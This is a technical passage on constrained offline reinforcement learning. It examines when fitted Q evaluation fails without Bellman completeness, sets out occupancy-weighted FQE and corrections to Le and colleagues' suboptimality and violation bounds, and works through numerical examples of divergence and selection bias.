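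| Method | Policies the data must cover | What the function classes must contain | How the multiplier player measures constraint costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Le and colleagues | All sequences of policies | Every Bellman update of every function in the class | FQE on the current policy |
| Hong and colleagues | Each fixed policy | The Q-functions of all policies and the density ratio of an optimal policy | Separate off-policy evaluation of the current policy |
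| Hong and Tewari | An optimal policy | The Q-functions of all policies and the density ratio of an optimal policy | Weighted average of recorded costs |

### Certifying the policy that comes back

The estimated duality gap of Le and colleagues can be untrustworthy even when the data cover an optimal policy. One example is a problem with one decision and two actions. The first action has a main cost of 1 and a constraint cost of 0, and the second has a main cost of 2 and a constraint cost of 1. The limit on the constraint cost is 0.4. The dataset contains 10,000 records of the first action and none of the second. The best policy takes the first action, so the data cover it perfectly.

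If unrecorded entries in the table stay at zero, FQI chooses the second action for every multiplier because its estimated cost is zero. FQE then estimates both the main cost and the constraint cost of the resulting policy as zero. The estimated gap shrinks until the algorithm stops, as in the earlier example where FQI always returned policy B. The returned policy has twice the cost of the best one and exceeds the limit by 0.6. Certifying this policy with FQE would require records of the second action, however good the data on the first action are.

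The method of Hong and Tewari avoids this particular failure because its opponent may assign the unrecorded action the highest cost that the function class allows. The same idea gives a certificate for a policy that the data do not cover. For any weights within the allowed range, the maximum of M over f, plus an allowance for sampling error, is an upper bound on the policy's true cost. Replacing c with g gives an upper bound on a constraint cost. This bound becomes large when coverage is poor, while an FQE estimate can be too low.

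In the combination lock, 10,000 attempts will typically get no further than state 14. If the constraint cost could be as high as 1 at every step from there on, the opponent can assign state 14 a total of 10. Ignoring sampling error, the best upper bound for the forward policy is then 0.9¹³ × 10, or about 2.5. This is far above the true value of 0.135, but it correctly rules out certifying the policy against a limit of 0.1, whereas FQE's estimate of zero would allow it. The bound is valid only if the function class contains the policy's true Q-function. If every function in the class were zero at state 14, the same calculation would also return zero.

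## Bellman completeness and when fitted Q evaluation fails

FQE can be inaccurate even with good data coverage. Each regression replaces the Bellman update of the previous function with the closest function in the class F. If F does not contain the update, the replacement adds an error that more data cannot remove, and such errors can grow from one regression to the next.

### Completeness and realizability

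A function class is realizable for a policy π and a given cost if it contains the true Q-function, Qᵖ. It is Bellman complete if applying the operator Tᵖ to any function in the class gives another function in the class. The inherent Bellman error measures how far a class is from being complete:

d = sup over g in F of ( inf over f in F of ‖f − Tᵖg‖ ),

where the norm is a root mean square over states and actions. In words, d is the distance from F to the Bellman update that F represents worst. The definition for FQI is the same, with the optimality operator T in place of Tᵖ.

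Completeness is a stronger condition than realizability. Repeatedly applying Tᵖ to a function in a complete class produces functions that stay in the class and converge to Qᵖ, so the class must contain Qᵖ or functions arbitrarily close to it. A realizable class may be far from complete, because realizability only requires the class to contain Qᵖ. FQE starts from an arbitrary function and produces many poor estimates before it approaches Qᵖ, so the class must also represent the result of applying Tᵖ to those estimates.

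When γ = 0.9, the concentrability coefficient is 12, and no policy can cost more than 10, an inherent Bellman error of d = 0.01 adds about 2.1 to Le and colleagues' error bound for FQE. Collecting more transitions reduces the statistical error ε but not d.

A table with one entry per state and action is always complete. Some classes instead group states and give each group a single value per action. Chen and Jiang (2019) prove in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning* that such a class is complete under T exactly when, for every action, the states in each group have the same cost and the same probability of moving to each of the groups. Two positions of the racing car could have the same main cost and the same probability of moving to each group, yet lie at different distances from the centre of the lane. Grouping them would leave the class complete for the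 main cost but not for the lane constraint.

### What the constrained algorithm requires

For their final guarantee, Le and colleagues assume that F is closed under the evaluation operator of each policy that FQE evaluates, for the main cost and every constraint cost, and under the optimality operator for each weighted cost that FQI minimises. Each run of FQE or FQI adds one condition, so the racing car's eight runs per round add up to 800 conditions over 100 rounds. The designer cannot list these conditions in advance because the policies and multipliers depend on the data.

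The requirements are simpler for a linear class, whose functions are weighted sums of fixed features. If the class contains c and every constraint cost, it also contains c + λ · g for any multipliers. It must also contain the average next-state value of each of its functions, both when the next action follows any of the evaluated policies and when it minimizes the function. The second condition is harder to meet because the minimum of several linear functions is usually not linear. Both conditions hold in a linear Markov decision process, where the transition probabilities are linear in the features, but few real problems are known to have this structure.

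### A two-state example

Chen and Jiang cite work from the 1990s by Van Roy, Gordon and Tsitsiklis, who showed that methods of this kind can diverge even with very few states; FQE can diverge with only two.

Suppose there are two states, every transition leads to state 2, and all costs are zero. The function class has one parameter, θ, and assigns θ to state 1 and 2θ to state 2. The class is realizable because θ = 0 gives the true cost. Half the records come from each state and episodes start in state 2, so the policy visits no state more than twice as often as it appears in the data. The dataset can be as large as we like.

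For a current parameter θ, the regression target is 2γθ in both states. The next parameter θ′ minimises

(θ′ − 2γθ)² + (2θ′ − 2γθ)²,

which gives θ′ = 1.2γθ. With γ = 0.95, each regression multiplies θ by 1.14. FQE is therefore correct only if it starts at exactly zero, and otherwise the estimate grows without limit. The update has equal values in the two states, while every function in the class has twice the value in state 2. The best compromise is too low in state 1 and too high in state 2, and the next target depends only on state 2.

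A small change to the example shows how this divergence can hide a constraint violation. Let each step have a constraint cost of 0.05, so that the true total is 0.05/(1 − 0.95) = 1, and let the limit be 0.5. The function class now assigns 1 + θ to state 1 and 1 + 2θ to state 2. The true value is still at θ = 0, and each regression still multiplies θ by 1.14. If FQE starts at θ = −0.01, its first estimate for state 2 is 0.98. After 25 regressions the estimate is 0.47, which is below the limit, and after 50 it is −13.

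Constraint costs are never negative, so a designer would notice an estimate of −13. Clipping negative values to zero stops the estimate from diverging but does not correct it. The estimate falls to zero and stays there, which makes the policy look perfectly safe and hides the error. In the constrained algorithm, an estimate of zero also lowers the multiplier and removes the penalty from the upper value.

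Starting FQE from several different functions is a better check. When FQE starts from θ = +0.01, the estimate rises instead of falling, so the two runs end far apart. In a complete class, the effect of the starting function shrinks by a factor of γ with each regression.

The example also reveals a slip in how Le and colleagues define the inherent Bellman error for FQE. Their definition weights the norm by the visits of the evaluated policy, but their proof bounds the error in a norm weighted by the data. In the zero-cost example, the policy visits only state 2, where the function with parameter γθ matches the update exactly. The inherent Bellman error is therefore zero under their definition, and their theorem would imply an accurate estimate even though FQE diverges. The theorem also requires bounded functions, but capping θ would not make the estimate accurate, because FQE would then settle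 at the cap. In the norm weighted by the data, which the theorem needs, the closest function is about 0.6|θ| away from the update.

### Whether a richer class helps

Le and colleagues write that a sufficiently expressive class can generally make the inherent Bellman error arbitrarily small, but requires more data. The two-state example shows that enlarging a class can increase the error before reducing it. With zero costs, a class that contains only the zero function is complete, since the update of zero is zero. Adding the functions with other values of θ destroys completeness. Adding every remaining function on the two states restores it, and all three classes are realizable.

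Chen and Jiang note that adding functions to a class never harms realizability but may break completeness, because the class must then also represent the Bellman updates of the new functions. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability* (2022) adds that a richer class can violate completeness more severely. The class of all functions is always complete, but its pseudo-dimension equals the number of state-action pairs, so the learner cannot generalise from one state to another. Short of that extreme, the effect of a larger neural network depends on the decision process. Noisy transitions probably help, because averaging over many next states tends to give smooth updates that are easier to represent.

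Le and colleagues acknowledge that one cannot in general estimate the inherent Bellman error from data. A large regression loss may arise because Qₖ missed part of the update or because the targets are noisy. Chen and Jiang analyse an algorithm that separates the two by fitting the same targets with a second, richer class. A designer can use the same idea to partially test FQE. If a more flexible model predicts the targets on held-out records clearly better than Qₖ does, then Qₖ has missed part of the update. If it does no better, both models may have missed the same part.

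### The limits of realizability and coverage

A different algorithm, which minimises the squared difference between a function and its own target, would solve the two-state problem. For γ = 0.95 and zero costs, the objective is (θ − 1.9θ)² + (2θ − 1.9θ)² = 0.82θ², which is smallest at the correct answer, θ = 0. This works because the transitions are deterministic. Chen and Jiang show that when transitions are random, the objective has an extra term, γ² times the variance of the next state's value, which can give a wrong function a lower objective value than the true one.

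*Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2021) proved Chen and Jiang's conjecture that no algorithm can learn efficiently from realizability and good coverage alone. In its construction, the first of two actions leads to a known reward, and the second leads to an intermediate state drawn at random from a hidden subset. States in this subset lead to state X with probability α and otherwise to state Y. The other intermediate states, which no policy can reach, lead to state Z with probability β and otherwise to Y. The process then stays in X, Y or Z and earns a reward per step of 1 in X, 0 in Y and α/β in Z. These rewards give all intermediate states the same value, whichever of them are in the hidden subset.

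There are two versions of the problem:

| | Share of states in the hidden subset | α | β | Records leading to X | Records leading to Z | Records leading to Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/8 | 3/8 | 1/2 |
| Second version | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 3/8 | 1/2 |

The dataset samples the intermediate states evenly, so the overall frequencies are the same in both versions. The reward in Z would distinguish them, but the data contain no records from Z, which the coverage condition permits because no policy can reach Z. Repeated records from the same intermediate state would also help, but they are rare when there are many intermediate states. Foster and colleagues prove that the number of records needed grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of states. This holds even though the concentrability coefficient is at most 16 and a class of two functions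 contains the Q-function of every policy.

The result also applies to evaluating a fixed policy. Suppose the rewards are constraint costs, γ is 0.9 and the policy always takes the second action. Its total cost is 2.03 in the first version and 4.05 in the second. If the limit is 3, the policy is safe only in the first version, and no method can reliably tell whether it is safe when the dataset is too small.

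Foster and colleagues attribute the difficulty to over-coverage, meaning that the data include states no policy can reach. State 1 plays the same role in the two-state example. Without its records, each regression would multiply θ by γ and FQE would converge. A second theorem covers data collected by real policies, which cannot include unreachable states. The required number of records is still at least the smallest of three quantities. One grows with the number of states, one grows exponentially with the concentrability coefficient, and one grows exponentially with the horizon 1/(1 − γ).

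Foster and colleagues left open whether complete trajectories would help more than separate transitions. A later paper with the same main title, *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), shows that complete trajectories do not remove the barrier for evaluating a policy. *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Learning in Offline RL* (2024) shows that they do allow statistically efficient learning under a stronger condition, that the Q-functions of all policies, not only the evaluated one, are linear in known features. The racing dataset consists of whole drives, but FQE treats them as separate transitions and so cannot benefit.

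*The Role of Inherent Bellman Error in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) suggests that such impossibility results motivate assuming completeness. *Batch Value-function Approximation with Only Realizability* (2020) instead assumes only a realizable class but requires stronger coverage, meaning that the probability of any transition is at most a fixed multiple of its next state's probability in the data. The construction of Foster and colleagues violates this condition because the data omit Z. The two-state example satisfies it, so the failure there is due to FQE rather than the data.

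### Occupancy-weighted fitted Q evaluation

van der Laan and Kallus (2025), in *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting*, keep FQE's targets but give the records different weights. They trace the instability to a mismatch of norms. The Bellman operator brings any two functions closer together when we measure their largest difference, but regression measures distance by a root mean square over the data. In the two-state example with γ = 0.95, take two functions whose parameters differ by 1. The update shrinks their largest difference from 2 to 1.9, but increases their root-mean-square difference over the data from 1.58 to 1.9.

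They remedy this by weighting the regression to match the states and actions that the evaluated policy π visits. Suppose π starts from a state drawn from the data and stops after each step with probability 1 − β. The discounted occupancy d_β is the distribution of the state-action pair at which it stops, and β may differ from the discount factor γ. Each record's weight is the density ratio w = d_β/μ, the frequency of its state-action pair under d_β divided by that pair's frequency in the data.

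With this weighting, the update brings functions closer together. Let h be the difference between two functions. A fraction β of the occupancy comes from taking one more step from the occupancy itself, so

β × E[h² one step after a draw from d_β] ≤ E[h² under d_β].

The update multiplies the average next-step value of h by γ, so the result's root mean square is at most γ/√β times that of h. The regression then projects the result onto F in the same norm, which cannot increase distances if F is closed and convex. The combined factor γ/√β is below 1 when β > γ². A larger β gives faster convergence but can make the weights more uneven, and van der Laan and Kallus suggest β = γ as a natural default.

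For β = γ = 0.95, the occupancy in the two-state example is 2.5% in state 1 and 97.5% in state 2. The records get weights of 0.05 and 1.95, and each regression multiplies θ by about 0.956, below the general bound of 0.975. The table below shows the estimates for the policy whose true constraint cost is 1, starting from θ = −0.01.

| Regressions | Standard FQE | Standard FQE, clipped at zero | Occupancy-weighted FQE |
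|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| 25 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.99 |
| 50 | −13.0 | 0 | 1.00 |

### Estimating the weights

In practice, the learner has to estimate the density ratios. van der Laan and Kallus do this with a separate sequence of regressions, which needs a second function class that contains the true ratio. Some error in the estimates is tolerable. In the two-state example, FQE converges as long as state 1 has less than about 18% of the total weight, which is seven times its correct share. The method still needs coverage, because reweighting cannot make up for a state missing from the data.

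In their finite-sample bound, an error in the weights matters only to the extent that Bellman updates fall outside F, so it is harmless when F is complete. If F contains Qᵖ but is not complete, the effect of the weight error shrinks as the estimates approach Qᵖ. Standard FQE is equivalent to setting every weight to 1, and the error in these weights does not shrink with more data. If F does not contain Qᵖ, FQE with exact weights converges to a function at most 1/(1 − γ/√β) times as far from Qᵖ as the best function in F, or about 39 times for β = γ = 0.95.

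A constraint depends only on the Q-function's average over starting states, and the estimate of this average can be more accurate than the estimate of the Q-function itself. If the occupancy begins from the true starting states, β equals γ, and adding a constant to any function in F gives another function in F, then exact weights give the correct average cost even when F does not contain Qᵖ.

The experiments support the explanation but show a smaller benefit when the weights are estimated. With exact weights, the method stayed stable on Baird's seven-state example, while standard FQE slowed down or diverged as the behaviour policy moved away from the evaluated one. It also prevented divergence in random processes with 100 states, where the function class contained the true Q-function but was not complete. The test with estimated weights used a version of CartPole, in which the agent balances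 a pole on a cart, with 25,000 transitions per dataset. Weighting reduced the mean error from 6.00 to 5.15 (about 14%) and improved the estimate in 44 of 50 datasets. Standard FQE did not diverge there, and the two policies differed only in how randomly they acted, so this experiment provides little evidence about severe mismatch.

Van der Laan and Kallus analyse the evaluation of one fixed policy. A constrained learner could reuse each policy's weights for the main cost and all the constraint costs, because the density ratio does not depend on the cost. For the racing car, two sets of weights per round would be enough for all six runs of FQE. However, their full guarantee for estimated weights requires the policy to take every recorded action with positive probability, and FQI returns deterministic policies. Adding a little randomness to each policy would meet this condition, provided the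 designer also deploys the randomised version. Their theory also excludes ordinary neural networks of fixed size, because these do not form a convex class.

The weighting does not fix fitted Q iteration (FQI), because FQI's policy changes from one regression to the next, so there is no single occupancy to weight by. Even with accurate evaluation, the search for a best response can fail because F is not closed under the optimality operator, and the estimated gap will then be too small.

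## The bounds on suboptimality and constraint violation, premise by premise

When the estimated gap falls to the threshold ω, the algorithm stops and returns a mixture π̂. Le and colleagues bound the cost and the constraint violation of this mixture in their Theorem 4.4. The cost bound follows from the stopping test alone, with fewer assumptions than their proof uses. The violation bound, as printed, is too loose to be informative for any budget, but a small correction fixes it. Both bounds require FQE to be accurate for policies that the learner chose with the same data, and the proof does not establish this.

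### What the theorem states

Let C̄ and Ḡ be the largest possible discounted totals of the main cost and of any constraint cost. The combined cost c + λ · g then has a total of at most V̄ = C̄ + BḠ. The theorem assumes finite concentrability and Bellman completeness. If the number of transitions is at least of order V̄⁴/ε², times a factor for the flexibility of the function class, then with probability at least 1 − δ

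C(π̂) ≤ C* + ω + (4 + B)γ/(1 − γ)³ × [ √β_μ ε + 2γ^(K/2) V̄ ],

and no constraint cost of π̂ exceeds its limit by more than 2(V̄ + ω)/B + ε_FQE. Here ε_FQE is the earlier bound on the error of FQE, with d = 0 and V̄ in place of C̄.

As before, ε is the error of one regression, β_μ is the concentrability coefficient and K is the number of regressions. The cost bound comes from a simpler inequality,

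C(π̂) ≤ C* + ω + ε_BR + (2 + B)ε_FQE,

into which Le and colleagues insert their error bounds for FQI and FQE. They then merge the two terms by giving both the larger horizon factor. This step is expensive. With γ = 0.9 and B = 30, the separate terms multiply √β_μ ε by 1,800 + 32 × 30 = 2,760, and the merged term multiplies it by 30,600.

### The bound on cost

The simpler inequality follows from the stopping test in two steps. The first starts from the mixture's true cost:

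C(π̂) ≤ Ĉ(π̂) + ε_FQE ≤ Û + ε_FQE ≤ D̂ + ω + ε_FQE.

The middle inequality holds because Û is the estimated main cost plus a penalty that cannot be negative, and the last one is the stopping test. The second step bounds D̂, the estimated Lagrangian value of the policy π̃ that FQI found for the test:

D̂ ≤ L(π̃, λ̂) + (1 + B)ε_FQE ≤ D(λ̂) + ε_BR + (1 + B)ε_FQE ≤ C* + ε_BR + (1 + B)ε_FQE.

The last inequality is weak duality, and combining the two steps gives the result. For a budget of 3, a threshold of 0.02, an evaluation error of 0.01 and an exact best response, the mixture's cost is at most 0.07 above the optimum. Bounding the true gap first, as in the earlier calculation, would give 0.10, because the true gap also depends on the mixture's constraint costs. The cost bound holds even if the estimates of those constraint costs are inaccurate.

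FQE can invalidate this argument only by underestimating the mixture's main cost, or overestimating the costs of π̃, by more than ε_FQE. In the earlier example where FQE estimated policy A's constraint cost at half its true value, the test accepted a mixture with twice the permitted constraint cost. The bound on the main cost still held because the mixture's main cost was 0.2 and the optimum was 0.6.

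Le and colleagues take a different route. They assume that every policy πₜ is nearly a best response to its own multipliers λₜ, which gives

average of L̂(πₜ, λₜ) ≤ C* + ε_BR + (1 + B)ε_FQE,

where ε_BR must now bound the shortfall in every round. They then use the no-regret property to claim that Û exceeds this average by at most ω. But the amount by which Û exceeds the average is the multiplier player's regret, and the algorithm tests the gap instead. If each πₜ is a best response under the FQE estimates, the regret is at least as large as the gap, because the average of the lowest values at the separate multipliers cannot exceed the lowest value at their average.

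The regret can exceed the gap, as two rounds of the two-policy example show. Suppose the multipliers are 0.8 and then 1.2, all values are exact and the budget is 3. The best response is policy A in the first round, with a value of 0.48, and policy B in the second, with a value of 0.52, so the average is 0.50. The even mixture of the two policies has an upper value of 0.80, so the regret is 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30. At the average multiplier of 1, the lower value is 0.60, so the gap is 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20. With a threshold of 0.25, the algorithm would stop even though the regret is above the threshold.

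The regret is guaranteed to be below ω only after the number of rounds in Theorem 4.1, but the algorithm may stop much earlier. The derivation from the test avoids this problem without changing the constants. It also needs a good best response only once, in the final test. It holds for any rule that sets the multipliers, including the one with the misprinted sign.

### The bound on constraint violation

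The penalty in Û is B times the estimated largest excess v̂. The test and the bound on D̂ therefore give

B · v̂ = Û − Ĉ(π̂) ≤ C* + ω + ε_BR + (1 + B)ε_FQE − Ĉ(π̂).

If main costs are nonnegative and FQE returns no negative values, then Ĉ(π̂) is at least zero. Since C* is at most C̄,

v̂ ≤ ( C̄ + ω + ε_BR + (1 + B)ε_FQE ) / B,

and the true excess is at most ε_FQE larger. Costs may also be negative, as in the grid experiment, where reaching the goal has a cost of −1. In that case C̄ stands for the difference between the highest and lowest possible totals.

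Lemma C.2 of Le and colleagues bounds the estimated excess by 2(C̄ + ω)/B, which is twice the bound above when values and best responses are exact. The 2C̄ term arises because the proof lets the estimated main cost range from −C̄ to C̄, although the costs in their problem are nonnegative. The proof also applies the stopping test separately to each player's possible gain, which gives 2ω even though the two gains together are at most ω.

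The lemma contains no error terms because it uses only estimated costs. It assumes that some policy satisfies the limits according to FQE, and that the test uses the lowest estimated value over all policies. The direct derivation compares the mixture with a policy that truly satisfies the limits, so it needs neither assumption, but its result includes the errors of FQE and FQI.

Le and colleagues then weaken the lemma in the last lines of their proof. They replace C̄ by the larger V̄, and the theorem's first slack term becomes

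2(V̄ + ω)/B = 2Ḡ + 2(C̄ + ω)/B.

This term never falls below 2Ḡ, however large the budget. But a constraint cost cannot exceed Ḡ, so with a nonnegative limit the excess cannot exceed Ḡ either, and the bound is true but uninformative. For C̄ = Ḡ = 1, B = 30 and ω = 0.1, the lemma bounds the excess by 0.073 and the theorem bounds it by 2.07, although the excess cannot exceed 1.

Le and colleagues print the same term in the published conference version. They add that each constraint will be approximately satisfied if B and K are large enough and ε is small enough. This is correct for the lemma but not for the printed theorem. Keeping C̄, which still appears in the preceding line, fixes the theorem. Reading C̄ and Ḡ as limits on the cost of a single step, as the main text defines them, would not fix the printed bound, because V̄ would then no longer bound the value functions, as the appendix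 requires it to.

When Slater's condition holds and the budget exceeds ‖λ*‖, the size of the optimal multipliers, a tighter bound is available. Breaking the limits by v(π̂) can then lower the main cost by at most ‖λ*‖ · v(π̂), so

v(π̂) ≤ ( ω + ε_BR + 2(1 + B)ε_FQE ) / ( B − ‖λ*‖ ).

As in the exact case, these bounds are most useful for choosing ω and B before training. After training, v̂ + ε_FQE bounds the violation directly.

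### How much data the theorem asks for

The version with explicit constants requires the number of transitions to be at least 24 × 214 × V̄⁴/ε² times a sum of logarithms. With C̄ = Ḡ = 1 and a budget of 30, V̄ is 31, so at ε = 0.1 the factor multiplying the logarithms is about 4.7 × 10¹¹. For a function class with a pseudo-dimension of 1,000, the logarithms raise the required number of transitions to about 8 × 10¹⁵.

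Even this amount of data would not give a usable guarantee. With γ = 0.9 and perfect coverage (β_μ = 1), the theorem would guarantee only that the mixture's cost is at most 3,060 above the optimum, although no policy's cost exceeds 1. Lowering this bound to 0.1 would require an ε of about 0.0000033 and more than 4 × 10²⁰ transitions, ignoring logarithmic factors.

FQE needs less data than this. Although Le and colleagues use V̄ for both FQI and FQE, only FQI works with the combined cost. FQE estimates the main cost and each constraint cost separately, and each has a range of 1 in this example. Removing the factor 31⁴ (about 920,000) from the requirement for FQE leaves about 510,000 transitions at ε = 0.1 before the logarithms. The horizon factors and the logarithms still make the total impractical.

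### Choosing the budget

A larger budget reduces the slack in the violation bound, but it has three drawbacks. It gives evaluation error more weight in the cost bound, increases the number of rounds in proportion to B², and widens the range of the cost that FQI has to minimise. The table shows this for one constraint, C̄ = Ḡ = 1, ω = 0.1, ε_FQE = 0.01 and an exact best response. The number of rounds comes from Theorem 4.1.

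| Budget | Bound on cost above C* | Bound on violation without Slater's condition | Bound on violation if ‖λ*‖ = 1 | Rounds | V̄⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.39 | 0.090 | 10,000 | 256 |
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.036 | 110,000 | 15,000 |
| 30 | 0.42 | 0.057 | 0.025 | 1.0 million | 920,000 |
| 100 | 1.12 | 0.031 | 0.021 | 11 million | 104 million |

At a budget of 100, the cost bound is useless because no policy's cost can exceed 1. Neither violation bound can fall below 2ε_FQE, or 0.02, at any budget. A designer who knows that ‖λ*‖ is about 1 has little reason to set the budget above 10, where the violation bound is already 0.036. A designer who doesn't know this needs a budget between 30 and 100 to get an equally small violation bound, and the cost bound is weak at that budget.

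The cost bound is often tighter than the value in the table. The factor 1 + B comes from the multipliers in D̂, and their sum ‖λ̂‖ is known, so ‖λ̂‖ can replace B. If the average multiplier ends up near 1, the bound for a budget of 30 falls from 0.42 to 0.13. The same replacement lowers the violation bounds to 0.047 without Slater's condition and 0.015 with it.

### Functions and policies fitted to the same data

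So far ε_FQE has denoted a bound that holds for every FQE value in the test. The theorem for FQE treats the policy and the previous function Qₖ₋₁ as fixed, but the learner fits both to the same records.

If Qₖ₋₁ were fixed, the average target for a given state and action would be the exact Bellman update of Qₖ₋₁, and the regression would be an ordinary one with unbiased noise. But Qₖ₋₁ is fitted, and its errors at the recorded next states may not be typical of its errors elsewhere.

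In an extreme case, the states are continuous and Qₖ₋₁ is correct everywhere except at the recorded next states, where it is 0.1 too low. The exact Bellman update averages over all possible next states, so these errors do not affect it, but every target in the dataset is too low by 0.1γ. When γ = 0.9, the next function can have zero regression loss and still be wrong by 0.09.

In *On Sample Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Deep ReLU Networks*, Nguyen-Tang, Gupta and colleagues (2021) identify this step as a mistake in the analysis of Le and colleagues (2019). In their table of earlier results, they give no sample size for Le and colleagues' work and label its analysis improper. The error is in the proof and does not show that FQE is inaccurate in practice.

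A second problem arises when the proof moves from one policy to the mixture. FQE evaluates every stored policy, and each evaluation may fail with probability δ. To show that the mixture's estimate is accurate, Le and colleagues average the probability of success over a random draw from the mixture. Each of the T policies is drawn with probability 1/T, so the total is T × (1 − δ)/T = 1 − δ.

This calculation applies to the estimate for one randomly drawn policy and does not show that the average of all T estimates is accurate with probability 1 − δ. With 1,000 policies, δ = 0.05 and independent failures, about 50 estimates would fail, and the chance that none does is practically zero. If each failed estimate can be off by as much as Ḡ, together they can shift the mixture's estimate by about 0.05Ḡ.

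For policies fixed in advance, a union bound solves this second problem with little extra data. It adds up the failure probabilities, so the total is at most δ if each estimate fails with probability at most δ divided by the number of evaluations. The sample size depends on that number only through its logarithm. Evaluating two policies in each of a million rounds adds about 14.5 to a sum that is already above 17,000 in the example with a pseudo-dimension of 1,000.

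But the learner's policies are not fixed in advance, so counting the rounds is not enough. The guarantee has to cover every policy the learner could have returned. For example, suppose 50 of 1,000 candidate policies have cost estimates that are far too low. A learner that searches for low estimated costs may return one of these 50 in the first round.

### Bounds that hold for every candidate

One repair is a uniform bound, which holds for all functions and policies at once and therefore for the ones the learner picks. Nguyen-Tang and colleagues prove such a bound for regressions that reuse the same data. It covers every function that a regression might return, as an ordinary uniform bound does, and also every previous function that might have produced the targets.

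A finite class of N functions has N² pairs of a previous and a fitted function, so the log N term in the sample size becomes 2 log N. FQI returns a policy that is greedy for some function in the class, so covering the policies as well gives N³ combinations and a term of 3 log N. An infinite class needs a finite set of representatives. Greedy policies make this set harder to choose, because a tiny change in a Q-function can change the greedy action in many states.

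The neural networks that Nguyen-Tang and colleagues analyse need more data, because they grow with the dataset. If d is the dimension of the state-action space and α measures the smoothness of the Bellman updates, the number of transitions needed grows like 1/ε^(2 + 2d/α), where ε is now the final error. For α = 2d the exponent is 3, so halving the error takes eight times as much data instead of four. Nguyen-Tang and colleagues note that this rate is worse than the best possible rate for ordinary regression, and leave open whether data reuse makes that unavoidable.

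Their smoothness condition, α > d/2, also limits what the result covers. The racing car's state is an image of 96 × 96 pixels with three colour values each, so d is at least 27,648. Bellman updates would need smoothness of an order above 13,824, which roughly means that many well-behaved derivatives.

The alternative is to give each regression its own part of the data. Yang and co-authors did this in 2019, and their exponent is 2 + d/α, or 2.5 when α = 2d. The required data then also grows in proportion to the number of regressions. Splitting the racing dataset among 100 regressions would leave each with 940 transitions to train a network on images. Nguyen-Tang and colleagues conclude that splitting is preferable only when the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) is short.

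Both approaches evaluate a policy fixed in advance, so neither covers the choice of policy. The same is true of the more recent guarantee by van der Laan and Kallus for occupancy-weighted FQE. They estimate the weights on one sample and run the regressions on another. They note that if both steps use the same sample, the error may also depend on how complex or unstable the weight estimator is. Cross-fitting, in which the two halves of the data swap roles, lets every record contribute to both steps, but a policy learned from the data still depends on them.

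### Separate data for the multipliers

Research on constrained classification offers a way to avoid counting every candidate policy. In *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*, Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018) play the constrained game on two datasets. The first player fits a classifier to a training set given the current multipliers, and the second adjusts the multipliers according to the violations on a separate validation set.

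The validation set thus affects the classifier only through a few multipliers. In the version with the most general guarantee, Cotter and colleagues restrict the multipliers to a finite grid and use a deterministic training procedure. Each grid point then leads to exactly one classifier, and the training set alone determines the list. The candidates are therefore fixed before the game uses the validation set, so a union bound over the grid is enough.

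For m constraints whose losses lie between 0 and 1, the difference between the violation on the validation set and the true one is, with probability 1 − δ, less than

√( ( m ln(10/ε) + ln(2m/δ) ) / (2n) ),

where n is the size of the validation set and ε here is the tolerance of the optimisation. The formula does not contain the complexity of the classifier. With two constraints, 10,000 validation examples, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, it gives 0.030. For a single classifier fixed in advance the figure would be 0.015, so letting the multipliers respond to the validation set only doubles the allowance.

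The method loses some accuracy because the classifier trains on less data. Cotter and colleagues measured this on simulated points from two overlapping clusters, requiring the classifier to recognise at least 97% of the positive cases. Their baseline used the combined training and validation sets for both players, so both methods had the same total amount of data. The two-dataset method came closer to meeting the requirement on new data but was slightly less accurate. It helped most with the largest neural network and least with a linear model, as expected if overfitting causes the violations. The guarantee does not apply to the algorithms in these experiments, which were simpler and did not use the grid.

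An offline policy learner could use the same idea by running FQI on one part of the data and FQE on the other. Suppose it also rounds the multipliers to a grid with a spacing of 0.01 before each run of FQI and fixes the random seeds. With a budget of 30, the grid has 3,001 points for one constraint and about 4.5 million for two. The natural logarithms of these numbers are about 8 and 15, so a union bound over every policy that FQI could return would loosen the error bound only a little. If no policy's constraint cost is more than 1 away from its limit, the rounding adds at most 0.01 per constraint to ε_BR.

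The duality gap is easier to preserve under this change than it is in classification. The two players of Cotter and colleagues use different data and so optimise different functions, and no single gap describes their game. In the algorithm of Le and colleagues, FQE produces both Û and D̂. If FQE always uses the second part of the data, there is still one estimated game, and the first part matters only through the quality of the best responses.

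The theoretical gain is smaller, however. A classifier's validation error is a plain average, but FQE has to fit functions to the held-out data, so its error still depends on the flexibility of the function class. For a finite class of N functions, the split reduces the term 3 log N to 2 log N plus the log of the grid size. The benefit is greater if FQE can use a simpler class than FQI, as long as that class is still close to Bellman complete.

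### Picking one policy from the mixture

Data reuse is most harmful when a designer picks a single policy by its estimates, as Le and colleagues suggest for anyone who does not want to deploy a mixture. A natural rule is to take the policy with the lowest estimated main cost among those whose estimated constraint costs are within the limits. Both the constraint check and the choice of the lowest main cost favour policies whose costs FQE has underestimated.

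Suppose the mixture contains 100 policies, each with a true constraint cost of 0.45 against a limit of 0.4. FQE's estimates are right on average for each policy, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 0.05. About 16 of the estimates will fall below the limit by chance. The lowest will be about 0.125 too low on average, or 0.325, which makes an unsafe policy look comfortably safe. With 10 policies, the lowest estimate is 0.077 too low on average, and with 1,000 it is 0.162 too low, so the problem gets worse as the game runs longer and adds policies.

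The mixture's own estimate does not have this bias, because it averages all 100 estimates instead of selecting the lowest. Independent errors largely cancel, leaving a standard deviation of 0.005. The estimate would be close to 0.45 and correctly show a violation.

In practice the errors are not independent, because every run of FQE uses the same records. Shared errors shift all the estimates together, so they do not change how the policies rank, but averaging over the mixture does not cancel them. If any two errors have a correlation of 0.75, the lowest of the 100 estimates is about 0.063 too low on average, half as much as with independent errors. The standard deviation of the mixture's estimate rises from 0.005 to about 0.043.

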